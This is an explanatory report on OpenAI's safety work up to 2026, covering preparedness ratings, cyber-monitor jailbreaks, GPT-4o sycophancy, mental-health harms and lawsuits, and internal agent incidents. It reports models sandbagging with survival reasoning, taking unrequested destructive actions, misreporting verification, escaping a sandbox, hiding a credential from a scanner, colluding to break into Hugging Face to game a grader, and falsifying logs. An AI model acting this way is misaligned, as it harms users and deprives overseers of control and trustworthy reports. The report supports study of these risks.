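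A short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. On one test about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model outscored the human experts.

Making the model more capable was harder. For biology, the team trained it to use a web browser and to spot errors that o3 had planted in laboratory protocols. The resulting model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, lower on the other three, and about the same on SecureBio's tests. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. This training hardly helped, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed at general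 skills such as managing its time.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the worsened model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

In cybersecurity that conclusion looks safe for the time, since o3 was well below High. The margin was smaller in biology, because OpenAI had written weeks before that its earlier models were on the cusp of High. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their training data was limited and that better supporting software might improve the model's performance. An attacker would have years to try adding data and improving the software.

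They also argued that similar models were already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. The researchers had not retrained the rivals, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. That supports the claim that this one release added little risk. But every developer can make the same argument about the last developer's model, and the researchers warned that a series of small steps could take open models to High without any obvious jump. OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High because of this kind of gradual progress.

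The experiments also gave a discouraging result for efforts to remove dangerous material from training data. OpenAI had cut some of the biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets.

### Cybersecurity: the first High rating

OpenAI's models quickly became better at hacking in the second half of 2025. GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, solved 76 per cent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI still rated both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

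OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model, released on 5 February 2026, as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Altman was more definite than the evidence, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills, so it used one test for each skill. A model had to pass all three tests before OpenAI would consider it High, but passing them did not prove that it was.

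| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Same level | Same level |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Completing an attack | Cyber Range, simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. But OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges, with three attempts at each, so the gap between 87 and 90 per cent is about three attempts out of 102. The larger difference was on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex worked out on its own that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, took it apart and broke in. In another scenario, it found a key that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off.

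Irregular, an outside security company, found a less clear improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks, 86 per cent to 68, but was slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The general reasoning version of GPT-5.2, run with different supporting software, did at least as well as the new model in all three of Irregular's categories. The new model solved none of the harder multi-stage scenarios. The High rating was therefore cautious, given the uncertain evidence.

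#### Weaker safeguards than in biology

The safeguards resembled those for biology, with a fast classifier, a reasoning monitor and bans. But security professionals need to do many of the things criminals do, so OpenAI gave logged-in users access to advanced cyber capabilities by default. People who used the riskier functions often had to verify their identity.

On hard test cases, the reasoning monitor caught 78 per cent of dangerous user prompts and 89 per cent of dangerous answers. About three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms, and OpenAI admitted that these could delay the detection of real attackers.

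Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past the monitor, and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. In another 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, which worked on 78 per cent of a set of forbidden requests when the attacker could try each up to 200 times.

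OpenAI decided to go ahead with the release and fix the six jailbreaks later. It reasoned that the monitor was only one layer of protection, and that a user who got past it could still be detected and banned. This was a lower bar than for ChatGPT agent. The difference may be defensible, because cyberattacks seldom kill thousands of people and defenders benefit from the same tools, but both models had the same High rating under the same policy.

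#### A disputed requirement for use inside OpenAI

On a plain reading, the April 2025 version of the framework required safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In the February 2026 card, OpenAI wrote that this wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods.

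The company added that it had no robust test for that ability. It monitored internal use of its coding models only after the fact, and said this would not be an adequate safeguard. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to sabotage or escape. But OpenAI had made the requirement depend on an ability it could not yet measure well, and a few months later its own agents caused trouble inside the company.

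OpenAI said it had only recently noticed the ambiguity. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* had raised it in July 2025, the week after that model's release, and also pointed out that OpenAI did not seem to measure autonomy.

### System cards as evidence

These system cards are among the most detailed public records of what Heidecke's group and its partners did. The table lists some of the main ones up to February 2026.

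| Model | Date | Preparedness rating | A telling result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Below High | 8% unsafe answers on harder harmful requests, against 29% for GPT-4o |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Solved no simulated network unaided |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology | Monitor caught 84% of hard dangerous cases |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Below High | Worsened version roughly matched o3 in biology |
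| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High in biology | Solved 27% of hacking challenges |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High in cybersecurity | Solved 76% of hacking challenges |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | By January 2026 | Below High in cybersecurity | Completed 8 of 15 simulated attacks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in biology and cybersecurity | Completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks |

A company's own test can show that a model can do something. If GPT-5.3-Codex breaks into a simulated network, it has that skill, no matter who built the network. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because better tools or more attempts might have changed the result. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats its scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

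Failures are even harder to interpret when a model underperforms on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it rates a model, so a model can't lower its score by openly refusing, but it still can by making deliberate mistakes.

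Models can be compared fairly reliably within the same system card, but often not across cards. In July 2025 OpenAI replaced its hacking challenges with a set on which models scored 30 to 50 per cent lower. It also lowered o3's score on the protocol questions after removing more of the answers that the model could look up online.

The cards are least conclusive on whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI publishes only a summary of each Safeguards Report, partly to avoid helping attackers, and sets no public limit on the number of jailbreaks. The post on ChatGPT agent argued that an outsider would find it practically impossible to disprove a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard.

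The cards are still worth taking seriously. OpenAI published failures it could have left out, including the six open jailbreaks and the British institute's ten-hour success. It also twice chose the stricter rating without proof that the model warranted it. A High rating costs the company money and annoys legitimate users, so the tests were evidently more than a formality, although neither High rating stopped a launch.

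### Disputes over testing time and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing. Some testers now had less than a week, and one of them called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

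The report also said that OpenAI had promised to retrain models on specialised data to see how dangerous they could become, but had published such results only for older, weaker models. It added that OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model, instead of the version it released. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that if the company was not keeping its promise on retraining, "the public deserves to know", as quoted by Outsource Accelerator.

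Heidecke defended the schedule, and Outsource Accelerator quoted him as saying that OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company also said that no agreed standard required retraining.

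Automation is a reasonable explanation for shorter testing when a computer can run a benchmark overnight, but it is less convincing for expert attacks and studies with human participants, which still take weeks. The six months spent on GPT-4 are an imperfect comparison, though, because OpenAI used part of that time to make the model safer.

OpenAI's later work answered some of the criticism. The gpt-oss experiments were the kind of retraining test that the company had promised, and the two High launches followed long campaigns by outside attackers. But OpenAI continued to rely on tests of checkpoints. Most of the attacks on the cybersecurity monitor used GPT-5.2 models, and Irregular and Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. SecureBio ran into the problem with checkpoints when ChatGPT agent's behaviour changed partway through its tests and the model began to give quick answers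 and score lower.

Some releases had no system card at first, or at all. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that writes long reports, about three weeks before publishing its card in February 2025. On 14 April it released GPT-4.1 without one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card.

The framework OpenAI published the next day does not rule this out. It covers every frontier model but does not define the term, and it promises public results only for "major deployments". The omission was probably harmless with respect to catastrophic risk, since o3, a more capable model released two days after GPT-4.1, was itself below the High threshold. But system cards also report how often a model gives unsafe answers and how often common tricks get around its safeguards. A company building a health app on GPT-4.1 needed those figures whether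 or not it counted as a frontier model.

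## Harm to ChatGPT users and what the group did about it

On 25 April 2025, eleven days after releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had passed the company's tests, but three days later OpenAI began withdrawing it because it flattered users excessively. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. Such flattery was more dangerous for delusional or suicidal users.

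### How a flattering model passed its tests

For each update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users tried different versions and the company compared their reactions. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

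Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what staff called a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. They set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), makes the warning sound weaker. In it, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things to check by hand, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Both accounts say OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B test liked the model, a decision OpenAI called "the wrong call".

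The cause was the mix of scores that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked good separately, had together weakened the main score that limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer about a weak business plan earns 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on the thumbs score, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. On the main score alone, the honest answer wins. If the thumbs score makes up 40 per cent of the total, the result changes:

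honest answer: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering answer: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now rewards flattery, although the main score is still higher for honest answers. With these numbers, this happens once the thumbs score counts for more than a third of the total.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. They also covered some high-stakes questions about health and suicide, but a model can answer those well and still encourage a delusion. Safety Systems did much of OpenAI's safety testing, so it was probably partly responsible for the gap. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters connect Heidecke with the decision to launch.

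Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but it was only a month old, and Altman had just complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an older version because it did not want to lose recent gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

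OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch checks. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. Under this rule, Model Behavior's doubts could have stopped HH, though someone at OpenAI still has to decide when such doubts are serious enough. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

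### Earlier warnings about heavy users

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more.

The researchers published the results in March 2025 and thought ChatGPT could help by suggesting a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for this, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI added the reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm. The researchers may not all have worked under Heidecke, but the delay is an example of safety staff having to persuade a product team because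 they could not overrule it.

That same month, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI also hired a full-time psychiatrist in March, according to Gizmodo. But its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company could not tell how common these cases were. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died.

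Heidecke gave an internal presentation in June on his team's work to protect vulnerable users. He told the Times that colleagues approached him afterwards to say how much the work mattered, and that some described relatives or friends who were struggling and offered to help.

In August, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The model might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a forbidden answer many messages later. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a second failure, in which classifiers meant to block dangerous answers underestimated how serious the content was.

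### The figures of October 2025

OpenAI published its first estimates of the problem's size on 27 October, along with results for an updated GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the analysis behind the estimates to Heidecke's team. This is one of the clearest links between his group and a published finding. The table takes its figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and the numbers of people they imply from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

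| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People, out of 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unwanted answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in unwanted answers on hard cases judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
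| Hard cases passed in automated tests, August's GPT-5 and the update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

An unwanted answer here is one that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. The three groups of users overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

Small detection errors can distort the estimates because the events are so rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of them, or 630. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, it adds about 100 false alarms, for a total of 730, which is close to the real number. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the total is about 1,630, more than twice the real number, and most of those are false alarms. These error rates are hypothetical, as OpenAI did not give the real ones in its announcement. The company warned that its estimates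 might change materially, and that it had to accept some false alarms to avoid missing real cases.

OpenAI's estimates also miss some people in trouble who never mention it to a chatbot. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers everyone who is vulnerable, though, and most of them would show no signs in a given week.

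The figures also can't show how much harm ChatGPT caused, because many people have such symptoms without using it. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who used it different amounts.

OpenAI measured the improvements against its own definition of a good answer. Staff wrote detailed guides, which they called taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and how the model should respond, and used them both to train the model and to grade it. The jump from 27 to 92 per cent therefore shows that the model learnt what OpenAI wanted to teach it. It doesn't show whether users were better off, and the clinicians' ratings are more useful for judging that.

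Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found smaller gains than automated tests had shown. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65 per cent cut would bring the total fall to about 74 per cent (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians found a fall of 39 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the clinicians were judging deliberately hard cases, but the model clearly improved less in the most difficult conversations.

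The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This is a modest level of agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. It also limits the precision of any score, because the experts would disagree about many of the answers that the automated grader marks right or wrong. The clinicians were not wholly independent of OpenAI, which recruited them from its Global Physician Network, a group it had also used for HealthBench. Some members of the wider group had written model answers for the project.

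Platformer also criticized one of OpenAI's examples of a good response. A user says they would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people, and the response praises human company but ends with a question about what makes conversations with ChatGPT better. The question invites the user to keep chatting and to compliment ChatGPT, yet the response met OpenAI's standard for discouraging dependence.

Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

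### Rerouting, parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send some sensitive messages to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) cites two reasons, that these models reason for longer and that they are trained in deliberative alignment. The router chose a model for each message, so it could move a user to the safer model in the middle of a chat and then back again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained this in response to users who objected to losing GPT-4o's answers in emotional conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

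According to OpenAI (2025), by October the router sent messages from people in distress to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when they had chosen a model without extended reasoning. They got quicker replies, but the safeguard now relied less on extended reasoning, the original argument for it, and more on how well OpenAI had trained the faster model.

OpenAI added parental controls on 29 September. A parent and teenager link their accounts, and the teenager's version of ChatGPT then limits content such as violent or sexual role play. Only the parent can switch off this filter. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory, voice or image generation. If the system detects signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification.

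The controls' weak point is that parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The teenager can also undo the link, although the parent is then notified, and a family that never sets up the controls gets no alerts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that people could get around its guardrails. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not specify who reviewed the alerts.

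Age prediction was meant to reach teenagers whose parents had done nothing. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety before privacy and freedom when these aims conflicted. The rollout began in January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. If the answer is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage restrictions. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can have the restrictions removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

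OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) includes no accuracy figures, so the company gave outsiders no way to judge how many teenagers the system missed or how many adults had to send a photograph of their face to get ordinary service back.

In an October interview with Platformer, Heidecke said there was "exploratory work" on connecting people with mental health experts, perhaps through a button in ChatGPT, since people in crisis might find that easier than switching to the phone app. He said OpenAI needed to do much more work with experts to find the best approach. He also wanted models to use their memory of past conversations to understand why someone was struggling.

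OpenAI later pursued versions of both ideas. In February 2026 it said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could be notified if the user seemed to need support. In May it introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time and only in serious cases. If a user mentions suicide in one chat and asks an apparently innocent question about medicines in another, ChatGPT can use the note to connect the two.

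OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe answers about suicide and self-harm rose by 50 per cent in long conversations and by 39 per cent across separate ones. Without the starting level, the 50 per cent rise could be from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. In October OpenAI had claimed over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations, a figure that can't rise by half, so the new test must have been harder or used a different standard. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain errors, and a note can make the model treat a user as suicidal or dangerous.

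### What Model Policy and the product teams each controlled

Model Policy mainly contributed the rules. The taxonomies behind the October figures were the kind of document it produced, and they overlapped with the research Andrea Vallone led in her last year there.

The product teams under Turley controlled much of what shaped how people used ChatGPT. Turley oversaw the April update, and his team had made daily and weekly return rates an important measure of success. Safety Systems' job advertisements do not list Model Behavior among its teams. Parental controls and the router needed both Safety Systems and the product teams, because the work involved defining distress as well as building the features.

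Heidecke's group was trying to reduce unhealthy attachment while the product side was trying to get people to come back more often, and these aims could conflict. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again.

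OpenAI says that returning users are a sign that ChatGPT is useful, which is probably true for most people. But HH, the version that flattered people most, had also done best on that measure.

### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their son Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and helped him plan his suicide. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't have contributed, but the flattering version from late March was already in use.

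Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, blames two changes to ChatGPT's written rules. A July 2022 guideline had required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI wrote that the model "should not change or quit the conversation" but must not encourage or enable self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TIME these instructions were contradictory.

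In principle, a model can keep talking to a suicidal user without helping them die, as a person can. A flat refusal may leave the user feeling rejected. In OpenAI's 2024 experiments on rule-based rewards, the policy had the model withhold methods while acknowledging the user's feelings. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond with empathy and withhold instructions. If so, the 2024 text may have recorded an existing practice. But a rule against ending the conversation is risky if the safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer, which OpenAI later admitted they could.

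The second alleged change dates from 12 February 2025, when Heidecke led Safety Systems. The lawyers say OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They allege Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Other things changed in those months, including the model itself, so the timing alone doesn't establish that the policy change caused the increase. If the lawyers have described the change correctly, Model Policy may well have been involved, given its job.

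The Raines also accuse OpenAI of cutting short its testing of GPT-4o in May 2024 to beat competitors. Heidecke had not yet taken over the group. They are suing Altman, three OpenAI entities, and unidentified employees and investors. The suit does not name Heidecke.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm and that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, The Decoder reported. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a model can recommend a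 crisis line many times and still give dangerous help at other times.

Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits that month, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions even when they had no history of mental illness, according to Fortune (2025). A California court began coordinating the cases in early 2026. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December.

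One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, three months after OpenAI began rolling out age prediction. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and did not end the conversation when he said he was thinking of suicide. His father told KQED that the chats convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that the safeguards were insufficient for a user his age. If the family is right, the protections of the previous autumn and winter should have prevented this failure.

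Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that the company rushed its safety testing, failed to act on internal warnings and collected children's data without proper consent.

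In the San Francisco cases, a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families could win by proving that a defective design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside those rules. The families have also sued for negligence, and that claim depends partly on what OpenAI's staff knew about the danger and when.

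## Agent failures inside OpenAI in mid-2026

While families were suing over what ChatGPT had told its users, OpenAI's staff were giving models long tasks and the tools to carry them out. Some of these models went well beyond their instructions. OpenAI described three such cases in July 2026, the month Heidecke's departure became public.

### GPT-5.6 and actions nobody asked for

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes on 9 July and called the largest Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to take actions the user had not asked for.

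The evidence came from deployment simulation. Staff took records of real coding sessions at OpenAI, cut them off partway, and had each model continue from the same point. Another model simulated the files and tools, so the models under test could not delete anything real. A monitor then read the chains of thought and graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had seen Level 4 behaviour only in artificial tests of the monitor.

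Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found a similar increase when its employees used the model for real work, though it described the absolute rate as low. In one case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. In another case, it wrote in a research draft that an equation had been verified, although it had information showing this was false. OpenAI suspected that part of the cause was Sol's tendency to keep trying where GPT-5.5 would have stopped.

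The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a perfect imitation. A more conventional test, which measures whether a model can finish a difficult task without overwriting the user's work, did not detect the change. Sol did as well as GPT-5.5 on the test's combined score.

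OpenAI had already described the tendency in a preview of the card, which seems to have been available by 27 June. On 12 July, three days after the launch, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded complaints from several developers. Individual complaints can't show whether deletions had become more common, but these describe the kind of harm the simulation had indicated.

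The testing found the problem, but OpenAI launched the model anyway and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks. Heidecke still led Safety Systems during most of the testing, so his group probably deserves some of the credit for the finding, though OpenAI wrote that its safety, alignment and post-training teams were all working on the problem.

### The long-running model

OpenAI designed another model to work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited number of staff were using the model under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways that tests before its internal release had not caught.

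In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest rules required entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the work publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but several other entrants had already used the idea.

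The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it broke out of the sandbox to do so. Earlier models had stopped at that point. In another session, the model disguised a login credential to keep a security scanner from recognising it, and told the user what it was doing.

Existing tests had missed this partly because they were built for models that work for shorter periods. Many of the controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced a result nobody would have approved.

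OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When they replayed a small set of sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, although OpenAI gave no figures. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. That seems generous for one of the misses, a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill and did no damage only because it timed out.

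OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July, so the pause and the repairs fell within Heidecke's tenure. They are a reasonable example of cautious practice, because staff noticed the problem while few people had access. But OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the company had left the new safeguards off during a set of cybersecurity tests that month to measure what the models could do without them.

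### The break-in at Hugging Face

Those tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string of text to prove that the attack worked. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access. Agents could still get software packages from an internal store, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in that store to reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers.

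The two models involved were Sol, with reduced safeguards, and a research model of similar size that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release it. It was probably not the long-running model described above. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treated the two incidents as separate, and OpenAI began the research model's reinforcement learning in May or June, around the time it was already announcing the long-running model's geometry result.

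The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had set up a message board inside the package store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

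The trouble started with tasks that may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the benchmark. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks, but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. Compared task for task, the difference is

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

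In July OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding one another. The agents believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version in use didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a judge that does, so the company may have scored its published results differently.

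Many agents recognised that they were acting outside their permitted limits. One reasoned that it still needed a solution, even though the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its task. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had seen affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These statements could both be true if the logs accurately recorded a misleading command. The 7 per cent figure is rough because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

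#### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
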